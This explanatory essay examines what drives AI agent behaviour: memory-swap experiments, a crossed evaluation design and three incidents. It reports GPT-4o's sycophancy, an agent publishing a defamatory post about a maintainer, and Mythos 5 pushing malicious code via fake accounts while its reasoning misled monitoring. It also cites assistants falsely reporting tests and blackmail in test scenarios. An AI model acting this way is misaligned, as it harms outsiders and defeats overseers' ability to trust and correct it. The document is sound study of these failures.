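Two assistants that run on the same model can behave differently because an operator gave them different instructions or because their memories have diverged. Suppose the payment company has instructed one assistant to be a cautious reviewer and another to be a fast fixer, and each has kept its own notes for months. If only the fixer skips the tests, a difference in weights can't be the reason. To find out whether the instructions or the notes are responsible, the company could swap the two assistants' notes and leave their instructions in place, or do the reverse.

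Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) made this kind of exchange in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They simulated a social network of fifty agents, all running on the same Qwen model. Each agent had a fixed persona prompt and wrote its own memory, which started empty. The agents had no tasks and could choose whom to interact with, through public posts, private messages or group chats.

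At set checkpoints, the software saved a copy of every agent. The researchers tested these copies outside the running world, so the tests could not enter the agents' memories or affect what happened next.

### Measuring the distance between agents

In a separate run, the researchers added a fifty-first agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They gave the saved copies 40 tasks, which they describe as a personality battery, and calculated 105 measures from the results. As in the camp study, they standardised each measure, here against the scores of the ordinary agents. An agent's distance from the average is then

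D = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + z₁₀₅²) / D_max

Each z is the agent's standardised score on one measure. D_max is the largest distance that the authoritarian agent reached at any checkpoint, and D = 1 corresponds to that distance. An agent with D = 0 would be average on every measure. Ordinary agents had a mean distance of 0.187 rather than 0 because hardly any agent is average on all 105 measures.

The researchers paired the authoritarian agent with twenty ordinary ones. For each pair, they tested the ordinary persona with the authoritarian agent's memory, and the authoritarian persona with the ordinary agent's memory. These are the average distances:

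| | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian agent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | 0.187 | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian persona | 0.567 | 0.898 |

The gap between an ordinary agent and the authoritarian one is 0.711. Giving an ordinary agent the authoritarian memory closes 0.417 of that gap, or 59%, and giving it the authoritarian persona closes 0.380, or 53%. Alisch and colleagues describe both as closing about 60% of the gap, with memory having a slightly larger effect.

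Memory came out ahead of persona in 15 of the 20 pairs, so its lead is probably real for this donor, though small. In the first pair tested, which came out ahead depended on how the measures were standardised.

D measures how far a recipient is from the average agent, but not in which direction. If there were only two measures, with the average agent at (0, 0) and the donor at (10, 0), recipients at (6, 0) and (0, 6) would both be 6 from the average, but only the first would have become more like the donor. Alisch and colleagues also plotted the agents on a two-dimensional summary of the 105 measures, where the recipients fall between the ordinary agents and the authoritarian one. This makes it more likely that the recipients moved towards the donor, although they may resemble it closely on some measures and hardly at all on others.

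### Why the effects add up to more than 100%

The two effects can add up to 112% because each percentage comes from changing one thing in an ordinary agent and leaving the other alone. When both change, their effects can overlap. If the authoritarian persona already makes an agent choose the harshest answer to a question, the authoritarian memory can't make that answer any harsher. Distances also need not add up when the changes go in different directions. Someone who walks 3 km east and then 4 km north has walked 7 km but is only 5 km from the start.

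The percentages also depend on which agent we start with. If we start with the authoritarian agent and replace its memory with an ordinary one, the distance falls from 0.898 to 0.567, which is 47% of the way back. Replacing its persona instead takes it 41% of the way back, so the two effects add up to only 88%. The remaining 59% after the persona swap is the effect of memory with an ordinary persona, compared with 47% with the authoritarian one. An operator who wants to repair the authoritarian agent needs the 47% figure.

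Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives a hypothetical example in which the yearly rate of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people is 12 among those who smoke and drink, 4 among those who only smoke, 3 among those who only drink and 1 among those who do neither. If the people who do both had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%. By the same reasoning, alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. Some cases need both causes, so preventing either would prevent them, and they are counted in both percentages.

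Giving the interaction its own share can make such figures add up to 100%. Lee and Wu (2023) did this in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* for deaths from oesophageal cancer, where the published percentages for five risk factors added up to 115.8%. Their method attributed 41.9% of deaths to single factors, 32.7% to combinations of factors and 25.4% to everything else. But it assumes that exposure to a risk factor never prevents the disease, and it doesn't divide a combination's share among its factors.

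For the agents, the same approach would attribute 59% to memory, 53% to persona and −12% to their interaction, but a share of a whole can't be negative. The variance calculation used for the word ratings avoids negative shares by squaring the effects, and would attribute 55% to memory, 44% to persona and 1% to the interaction. Those figures would change with a different donor.

Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, recommend presenting the separate and joint effects side by side, as the four distances above do. They also show that effects can add up exactly and still interact. Suppose an assistant gets two kinds of task equally often. In one, it skips the tests if it has either a persona that values speed or a careless memory note. In the other, it skips them only if it has both. Over all tasks, each cause alone makes it skip the tests 50% of the time,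 and the two together make it skip them 100% of the time. The causes seem to act independently, although in each kind of task the effect of one depends on whether the other is present.

### A memory written in character

Alisch and colleagues conclude that experience alone can change an agent's measured behaviour. The exchange doesn't quite show this, because the authoritarian agent selected and worded every memory entry while its persona prompt was in force. Its memory may therefore contain harsh judgements of other agents, or statements about itself that repeat the persona. An ordinary agent that reads such entries receives part of the authoritarian agent's instructions along with its experiences.

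The researchers accept that persona and memory are coupled in this way. They suggest, for example, that an agent with an anxious persona would be more likely to record that others had ignored it than an agent interested only in its tasks.

The same problem affects Alisch and colleagues' conclusion that which memory an agent has matters more than which persona. Distances varied more when the authoritarian persona had twenty different ordinary memories (a standard deviation of 0.075) than when twenty different ordinary personas had the authoritarian memory (0.043). But twenty agents with different personas wrote those memories, so some of the extra variation may come from the personas.

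To separate the effect of the events from the effect of how the authoritarian agent described them, a tester could have an agent with a neutral persona write notes on everything that happened to the authoritarian agent. If these notes affected recipients much less than the original memory did, most of the memory's effect would come from what the authoritarian agent chose to record and how it worded it.

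The coupling also means that old instructions can keep affecting an agent through its memory after they have been replaced. If the payment company tells its fast fixer to become more careful, the new prompt replaces the old one, but the notes written under the old prompt remain. Those notes may include a claim that small changes don't need tests. The company could then mistakenly conclude that its new instructions don't work, or that the model is careless by disposition.

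### Exchanges in the running world

The questionnaire studies found that a test battery may not predict what an agent will do, so Alisch and colleagues also made exchanges in the running world. They restarted the authoritarian agent's world from its final state, once unchanged and once with each exchange. In these exchanges, they moved an agent's conversation history as well as its memory, but left its persona prompt in place.

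The authoritarian agent had fallen silent before the end of the original run. An ordinary agent that received its memory and history took no actions on the platforms over the next 24 hours, compared with 49 in the unchanged version. The ordinary agent still wrote some reasoning each time it was activated, and in all 45 turns the wording was closer to the authoritarian agent's than to its own.

In the opposite direction, the authoritarian agent's reasoning was closer to the ordinary agent's in all 43 turns. But it took only 4 actions, which is much closer to its earlier silence than to the donor's 49. Similar wording is also limited evidence, because the recipient could imitate the donor's earlier text in the transplanted history.

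Leonard and Jacquelynn, a second pair, were both active agents with ordinary personas. With Leonard's memory and history, Jacquelynn's agent addressed 1,148 messages to particular agents, compared with 53 in the unchanged version. Leonard's regular partners received 37% of the 1,148. Jacquelynn's regular partner, who had received all 53 in the unchanged version, received 10%.

Leonard's agent, given Jacquelynn's memory and history, kept writing to Leonard's old partner. Leonard's account still followed that partner, so the platform continued to show the agent the partner's posts. The follow list was not part of the persona or the memory, but it affected what the agent did.

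The researchers also exchanged persona prompts between these two agents. They scored each result from 0 (the agent behaved like its unchanged version) to 1 (it behaved like the other agent). For the choice between private messages and public posts, the average score was .93 after an exchange of memory and history but only .13 after an exchange of personas. For the number of actions, both kinds of exchange scored .54.

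Memory and history together therefore seem to have influenced some behaviour in the running world more than the persona did, whereas memory and persona had similar effects on the test battery. The conversation history may explain the difference, since it contains many examples to copy, like the searches that the small Qwen model copied from the large one. No exchange moved the history without the memory, so the experiment can't confirm this. The averages come from only six transplants between two pairs of agents, and only two of the six exchanged personas.

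### One model and one donor

The experiment can't show how trained dispositions differ, because every agent had the same weights. Attributing to training the roughly 40% of the distance that a single transplant leaves uncovered would be a mistake, because an ordinary agent given both the persona and the memory would be identical to the authoritarian agent and so would cover the whole distance. Training affects all four combinations of persona and memory, since it determines how strongly a model responds to either.

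Rothman and Greenland describe a similar case in poultry. Some strains of chicken develop yellow legs if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the colour is hereditary, because only one of them develops it, while a farmer who keeps only that strain and varies the feed will think the cause is diet. Alisch and colleagues are in the second farmer's position, because they varied the persona and the memory in a model that responds to both. Another model might respond quite differently.

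*CAPE* (2025) found such differences in older models. The researchers gave models a 120-item personality test and falsified the record of their earlier answers to show that they had chosen option (c) every time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B then always chose (c), while other models chose it more often but not always.

The Claude Opus 4.5 agent that Fraile Navarro studied kept its persona in every test where the prompt was present on each turn, so the live results also don't mean that persona prompts are generally weak. But the history in those tests came from the same persona or from automated messages, so it didn't push the agent towards a different character. A fairer comparison with the Qwen agents would give Claude one persona's prompt and another's history.

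All twenty pairs also had the same extreme donor, about 14 standard deviations outside the ordinary population. Alisch and colleagues think it plausible that with other donors the persona would dominate the memory, or the reverse. The lack of tasks also matters, because an agent with nothing to do may rely heavily on its persona and memory, while a coding assistant also has a request, files and test results to respond to.

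*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an agent's persona affects its behaviour more than its memory settings do. The researchers ran thirteen agents for a week on a real social network for AI agents, changing the persona file, the model, or the operating rules and memory settings. Posts and comments averaged 9 words for an agent whose persona told it to speak rarely and 261 for one designed to explain things. Memory settings had a much smaller effect.

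Wilson and colleagues switched memory on or off instead of giving one agent another's memory. Their persona files also described how much to write, which is what they measured, and the message that started each session told the agents to follow their personality file. The direction of memory's effect varied too. Without memory, an agent with high autonomy wrote shorter posts (66 words instead of 89), and one with low autonomy wrote longer ones (93 instead of 85). There was only one agent per setting, so this difference could be chance.

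### Persona prompts and ordinary requests

A persona prompt is only a rough substitute for a user's request. The prompt describes a character in general terms and stays in place, while an employee who asks for a quick fix makes a single request about a particular task. That request also describes the situation, which can affect a model more than its persona does.

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, tested this with three text games about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft. All three games offered the same kinds of action, such as reading documents, talking to characters and running tests. The researchers gave three models ten personas each. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much variance in how the models gathered information as the persona did. Models talked most in the outbreak story, read most in the computer fault story and ran the most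 tests in the theft story.

That ratio depends on the personas and stories chosen, and most of the personas were rather abstract. Personas that referred to a specific action, such as learning through conversation, had more consistent effects across stories. When Wang and colleagues reworded one of these personas in abstract language, its consistency fell by 95%. A request to "run the tests before publishing" also names an action, so it might override a memory even when a persona described as careful would not. The exchange with the authoritarian agent doesn't test this, because the researchers never varied the request.

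## Three public incidents and the search for their causes

Researchers who swap memories or models in an experiment decide in advance what to vary and how many times to run it. When an assistant misbehaves in public, it usually does so once, and investigators have to work with whatever the developer or operator kept. How much they can establish depends largely on whether they can rerun the same model on the exact text it read.

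### The update that made ChatGPT flattering

On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to a new version of its model GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

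OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a longer account. In the last phase of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, with the developer deciding how much each signal counts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

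Each change had looked beneficial on its own. As an invented example of how such changes can combine, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal scores them 4 and 9. The main signal starts with all the weight, and two changes each move 15% of the total to the thumbs signal. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 7.4 to 6.45, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 6.9 to 6.8.

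OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. To check it, the company would have to train more versions of the model with different subsets of the changes, and even three changes can be combined in eight ways.

Restoring the old model answered the broader question of whether anything in the update caused the flattery. Largely the same people, with much the same memories and requests, used the old weights, then the new ones, then the old ones again. If the flattery began with the update and stopped when it was withdrawn, something in the update caused it. Saved memories alone can't have started it, since users already had most of them the week before.

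The start of the episode is better evidence of its cause than the end. As far as OpenAI reports, only the model changed on the Thursday and Friday. The recovery has two possible causes, because OpenAI changed the system prompt a day before it restored the old weights. OpenAI says the new prompt mitigated much of the harm, but that doesn't show that the old prompt was at fault, since a prompt can suppress a tendency that came from training.

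OpenAI also said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad increase. Restoring the old weights couldn't test memory's effect because memory was available throughout. The update may also have changed how the model responded to the same memories, and comparing the old and new weights wouldn't separate that interaction from the effect of the weights alone. OpenAI would have needed to ask both versions the same questions with and without users' memories. Jain and colleagues later compared other models' responses with and without memories and found effects ranging from nothing measurable to a large increase in flattery.

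OpenAI had run a better comparison before the release. In an A/B test, some users get the new version while others keep the old one, so a news story or a change of prompt during the test affects both groups. But this test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, which show whether people liked the model. The ratings had also become a training signal, so a model could pass the test because it had learned to win approval.

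OpenAI's other evaluations also generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users in the test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change. The agent replied with a link to a blog post in which it accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh describes the post as a 1,100-word rant that defamed him.

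The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents with little supervision. The agent's operator came forward anonymously after six days, and Shambaugh published their statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, along with the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. The file contained instructions for the agent to have strong opinions, push back when necessary, not let humans or other AIs intimidate it, support free speech and not be an asshole. Shambaugh found no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

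It is unclear who wrote which lines of the file. Shambaugh thinks a person wrote "Your a scientific programming God!" and the line about free speech, which mentions the "1st ammendment", because both contain mistakes. Other lines resemble typical AI writing, and the file invited the agent to update it. The operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared or changed. Either the operator wrote the free-speech line and forgot, or the agent made a mistake that looks human, so a line's style is weak evidence of its author.

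The diagnosis depends on who wrote the combative lines, even though the model reads the same words either way. If the operator wrote them, they were instructions and belong to the prompt. If the agent added them itself, perhaps after spending time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, they were a memory note, and deleting them might not help for long, as with the payment assistant's own note. The file described such files as the agent's memory, so the same text served as both persona and memory.

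The published file may also differ from the one the agent read when it wrote the attack. The agent could edit the file at any time, and the operator released it days later. A post by the agent contains a copy that matches the published file but lacks the last several lines.

The operator mostly sent the agent short messages. They had told it to blog frequently about its work, and when it reported a comment on its code, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One important sentence in their statement, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", is probably missing a "not", judging from the context.

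Even if the denial is true, the messages may have contributed. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, a user's wish to skip confirmation on minor chores led some models to act without asking when much more was at stake. Rathbun's operator repeatedly gave similar permission, but there is no record of whether the agent saved it.

Shambaugh's account also does not identify the model that wrote the post. The operator switched between several models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Several models may have written the agent's files, in which case the model that wrote the attack was also building on text other models had written.

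None of the comparisons in Kelley's test is possible when the model is unknown, the file has no dated versions, and the only surviving messages are a few examples the operator chose.

The record is more useful for deciding whether a person was in control. According to The Shamblog, the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. But an agent that acts without direction could still be following its training, its personality file or a standing permission. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote some of the personality file and the agent edited it further.

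Someone could load the published file into several current models, reject their code and count how often they retaliate. This would show whether the file can lead to an attack in those models, but not whether it did so in February. The test may also miss a rare outcome. If an agent with this file attacked after one in 1,000 rejections on average, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no attack in 1,000 trials. Public incidents are especially likely to be rare outcomes, because people don't write about agents that accept a rejection quietly.

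### Replaying an attack from a safety test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity exercise that required retrieving hidden data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately allowed access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

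In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so one explanation was that it had mistaken them for characters in the exercise. If so, the cause would be a false statement in its accumulated context, and correcting that statement should stop the attack.

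Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation with replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). In a replay, an investigator restores what a model had read up to a chosen moment, changes part of it, and lets the model continue many times. Fraile Navarro used the same method to find out why an agent had stopped being Paul.

The AISI researchers started their replays from the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They used compaction to replace the long transcript with a summary, which they then edited. Another model without internet access simulated the results of the agent's actions, so nothing the agent did could reach a real person.

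In every replay, the researchers changed misleading words such as "personas" to neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets, that their accounts had existed long before the exercise, that the attack would affect real people, and that it would not lead to the hidden data. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 per model.

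Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, however many clarifications it had read. When the researchers separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. The clarifications therefore changed its answers but didn't stop the attack. Since the attack went ahead without a mistaken description of the target, such a description can't have been necessary for it.

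An explicit order had much more effect. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Context could therefore control this behaviour, but Mythos 5 responded to a prohibition and not to the facts that should have made one unnecessary. The summary still listed the attack among its next steps. The order might also work better in the system prompt or the user's message, where an operator would normally put it.

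The starting point of a replay affects what its rate means. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action of some kind in 21% of its original runs, which estimates how often it does so under those conditions. The replays began in a run where an attack was already under way, so their 100% rate describes how hard the model was to stop in that particular case. That rate could also hide a small effect of the clarifications, which might have made the model more hesitant at an earlier stage, before it had a plan.

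### Reasons that all pointed the same way

The researchers also asked the models whether the maintainer was real and classified the reasons they gave. In about 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited an instruction file for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was simulated. But many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

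Mythos 5 also gave this answer more often as its attack went on. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed in 25 of the replays. It judged that in 18 of them these observations counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise, and that they favoured a link in only one.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suggest that training may have favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task. They lacked detailed information about the training, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. Testing it would require something like the retraining that could separate the effects of OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o.

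Anthropic had found a similar bias in Mythos 5's reasoning in separate incidents. In one, Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made the action look justified. An investigator who takes a model's stated reasons in a transcript as the cause of its behaviour could make the same mistake.

### The same history in other models

The researchers also gave the edited summary to other models. This made the replay a transplant, because those models inherited a plan that Mythos 5 had made. Three other Anthropic models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never continued it. Models that stopped usually did not undo the earlier hostile actions, much as the agents in the hedge fund simulation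 kept the stocks they had inherited.

To see how the models behaved without this particular history, AISI generated 100 other simulated exercises. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts at the exercise. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its reasoning when it did not:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
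|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 rarely went this far, although all three had often continued Mythos 5's attack in the replays, so the inherited plan probably had a large effect on them. The replay counts also included preparations for an attack, so the comparison is only rough. Mythos 5 attacked often in both experiments, which is better evidence of a disposition than the replays of its own run.

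Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 probably have different dispositions despite having the same rate. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of obstacles, so it might attack where there are fewer. The rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because it ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often, while the attack rate for OpenAI's models rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. However, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently if it took them to be real. The attacks were still outside the limits of its task.

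Recognising a test can also make a model look better. The possibility of an alignment test, one that checks whether the model respects its limits, appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but far more often in the reasoning of the newer Anthropic models. In the terms that Bauditz and colleagues use for people, the models had the same contact but may have construed it differently. The newer models may have become less willing to harm outsiders, or better at noticing when someone is checking. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

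Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day as AISI's. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models did better because of their training or because they were aware of being tested.

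Both also had a stake in the answer, because Anthropic had trained the model and AISI had given it internet access. Researchers from both worked with the full transcripts and discussed their findings with each other. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an outside evaluator, for an independent review.

### What the investigators could rerun

The three investigations differed mainly in what they could run again:

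| | ChatGPT update | Attack on Shambaugh | Mythos 5 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | both versions of the model, user feedback, test results | public activity, blog posts, a personality file of uncertain date, a few of the operator's messages | full transcripts, including the model's reasoning |
| What could be rerun | the old model, with the same users | nothing that reproduces the original conditions | an edited summary of the run, in many models |
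| Conclusion | the update caused the flattery | the agent probably acted without direction | the attack did not depend on a mistaken description of the target |
| Still unknown | which training changes mattered, and how much memory added | whether the model, the file or the messages led to the attack | why training produced this tendency, and why newer models attacked less |

OpenAI had the fullest access to its model but made the broadest comparison because it wanted to stop the flattery quickly. AISI could not change the training, but it learned more about the role of context by altering one summary and running the test hundreds of times.

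Rathbun's operator could have made a replay possible with little effort. Programmers routinely use version control, which records who changed each line of a file and when. It would have shown which lines of SOUL.md the agent had added and which version it read before the attack. The operator would also have needed to save the name of the model and the full text sent to it for each reply. Even then, an investigator would have had to run the replay fairly soon, because a provider may retire the model.

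## An evaluation that separates model, memory and prompt

A company that can run its assistant on copies of its files can find out why the assistant skips tests before an accident happens.

### Defining a skipped check

Because "carelessness" is too vague to count, the payment company could count the runs in which the assistant publishes a change without first running all the automated tests. The program's log shows whether and when the tests ran. The company should decide how to classify awkward cases before the runs begin, because once it has seen the results, it can too easily pick the rule that gives the answer it expected. For example, it might treat running half the tests as skipping them, and create separate categories for runs in which the assistant stops to ask the employee and runs in which it runs out of time.

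The log is better evidence than the assistant's closing message, because an assistant may report tests that it never ran. If a person or another model judges the conduct, the judge should not know which memory or prompt the assistant had. Scoring can change a result considerably. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, safety scores on most benchmarks differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on whether models chose from listed options or answered the same questions freely. This was partly because the two formats needed different scoring methods. A cruder scoring program that looked for key words would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

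### Choosing situations

The prompt is what the employee writes, and the situation is what the assistant finds when it starts work, such as a large change, a test run that takes an hour or a colleague's approval already on file. The company can find out which circumstances matter as the camp researchers did, by asking staff when they would expect someone to take a shortcut.

Published lists can fill some gaps. *PTCBENCH* (2026), which tests how stable models' personality traits are across contexts, cites a 2014 list by Rauthmann and colleagues whose eight dimensions are duty, intellect, adversity, mating, positivity, negativity, deception and sociality. The company could not adopt the list unchanged, because several dimensions have little to do with payment software and none is specifically for time pressure.

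Each feature should appear in several unrelated tasks, and the features should vary independently. If slow tests always accompany large changes, no analysis can show whether the slowness of the tests or the size of the change leads the assistant to skip the tests. The company should also set aside half of the situations until it has a prediction to test.

### Situations the developer did not train on

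Test results can be misleading if the developer has already trained the model on similar situations, as *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers used fictional scenarios in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar scenarios only reduced the rate to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%.

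Another version of the model learned from conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. It improved as much on the original scenarios as the version trained on similar scenarios, using about one twenty-eighth of the training text. It also did better on a broad automated audit, where training on the similar scenarios had not reduced misbehaviour. A tester who used only the original scenarios would have rated the two versions about equally safe.

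The same thing happened in a released product. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic ran the audits itself, and they can't cover every kind of misconduct, but they show that a low score on familiar scenarios may not carry over to others.

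The payment company can't know what its supplier trained the model on, but it can write test situations from its own work. Some should look nothing like a coding test, such as sending a customer a refund that requires a second calculation. A model that always tests its code but skips the calculation may have learned a narrow habit. The refund task might also be harder, so the company needs several such tasks before drawing that conclusion.

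### Models, memories and prompts

In a crossed design, each model meets every combination of memory, prompt and situation. The company could use five memory conditions:

- no stored memory
- an irrelevant note
- the transcript of a session in which an employee gave permission to skip the tests on one minor change
- the model's own note about that session
- another model's note about that session

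The prompts should include a neutral request and a hurried one, each in several wordings. Details that seem minor can matter. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so if the company has given its assistant its own name, the test should use that name.

Crossing is necessary because an average can hide opposite effects. One scaffold in *Safety Under Scaffolding* divided each question among several copies of a model. The average rate of sycophancy hardly changed, but the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. Memory also had opposite effects in *REM* (2026). With the same stored experience, three weaker models fixed 1 to 4 points more of the bugs in a coding benchmark, while the two strongest models fixed 2 to 9 points fewer.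 Each model had only one run per condition, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

Everything else should stay the same, including the heading above the memory and the memory's position in the context. When *What Is This Memory Useful For?* moved a memory to a different position, the answer changed in 8 of 12 pilot cases. In a larger run, the move changed 10% of the verdicts on whether a memory had helped.

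### What an irrelevant memory controls for

An irrelevant note serves the same purpose as the synthetic conversations that Jain and colleagues used. If a model skips the tests 2% of the time without memory, 5% with an irrelevant note and 60% with the permission note, the permission accounts for 55 points of the 58-point increase.

Some irrelevant memories have very little effect. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) examined how a stored memory changes the news outlets that models cite. A note about houseplants had no detectable effect on any of five measures in pooled results from six models. Two individual models seemed to react to it, but with 30 comparisons (six models on five measures), one or two would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. *VibeMemBench* (2026) put six sentences about dumplings, a sleeping cat and similar topics before coding tasks. Three models' bug-fix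 rates fell by 0.7 to 3.4 points, which chance could explain.

Longer material that resembles the task can do harm. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), accuracy fell by 16.4 percentage points when a model first read solutions to other problems. More than half of its wrong answers matched an answer to one of those problems. Solutions to the right problem gave results only 4.5 points better, a difference that could be due to chance. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), an agent whose summary contained invented, irrelevant facts looked things up 18% more often than an agent with no summary, perhaps because it was trying to check them.

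A few sentences about houseplants are therefore a poor control for a page of working notes. A better control would match the permission note in length, heading and tone but cover something else in the project, such as how employees like dates formatted. The condition without any memory is still useful because it shows whether this control itself has an effect.

### Which things to repeat

Repeating a run immediately may make the results look more consistent than they are. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* switched off the usual randomness in the model's answers, and repeats within one session agreed in all 1,157 cases, but some verdicts changed in a new session. The company should spread its repeats over several days and run the conditions in random order, so that a change in the supplier's service affects them all about equally.

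The evaluation also needs several notes from each model. A model that writes "skip tests for help pages" after one session may write "skip tests" after the next. A thousand runs with one note measure that note's effect precisely but reveal little about the notes the model usually writes. If a session produces no note, the company should assign it the rate measured without memory, as Liang and colleagues did in their permission experiments. Leaving the session out would make a model that rarely writes notes look as risky as one that always does.

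### Two models that look alike without memory

Suppose the company tests models A and B. In one session, an employee lets each of them skip the tests for a change to a help page, and each writes a note about it. In new sessions, the models work on payment code. These invented figures show how often they skip the tests, averaged over all the situations:

| | No memory, neutral prompt | No memory, hurried prompt | Permission note, neutral prompt | Permission note, hurried prompt | Average |
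|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 10% | 60% | 80% | 38% |
| Model B | 2% | 6% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Both | 2% | 8% | 35% | 49% | 23.5% |

Without memory, A skips the tests 6% of the time on average and B 4%. With 200 runs of each model, chance would often produce a gap that large, so in a conventional test the models would seem about equally careful. With their notes, A skips the tests 70% of the time on average and B 14%. The Claude models that Liang and colleagues tested differed in a similar way.

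To get the variance shares, we compare averages, as in the example with the word ratings. A's average is 14.5 points above the overall average of 23.5%, and B's is 14.5 below, so the model contributes 14.5², or 210.25. The average is 5% without memory and 42% with a note, each 18.5 points from the overall average, so memory contributes 342.25. The averages for the two prompts are 18.5% and 28.5%, each 5 points from the overall average, so the prompt contributes 25.

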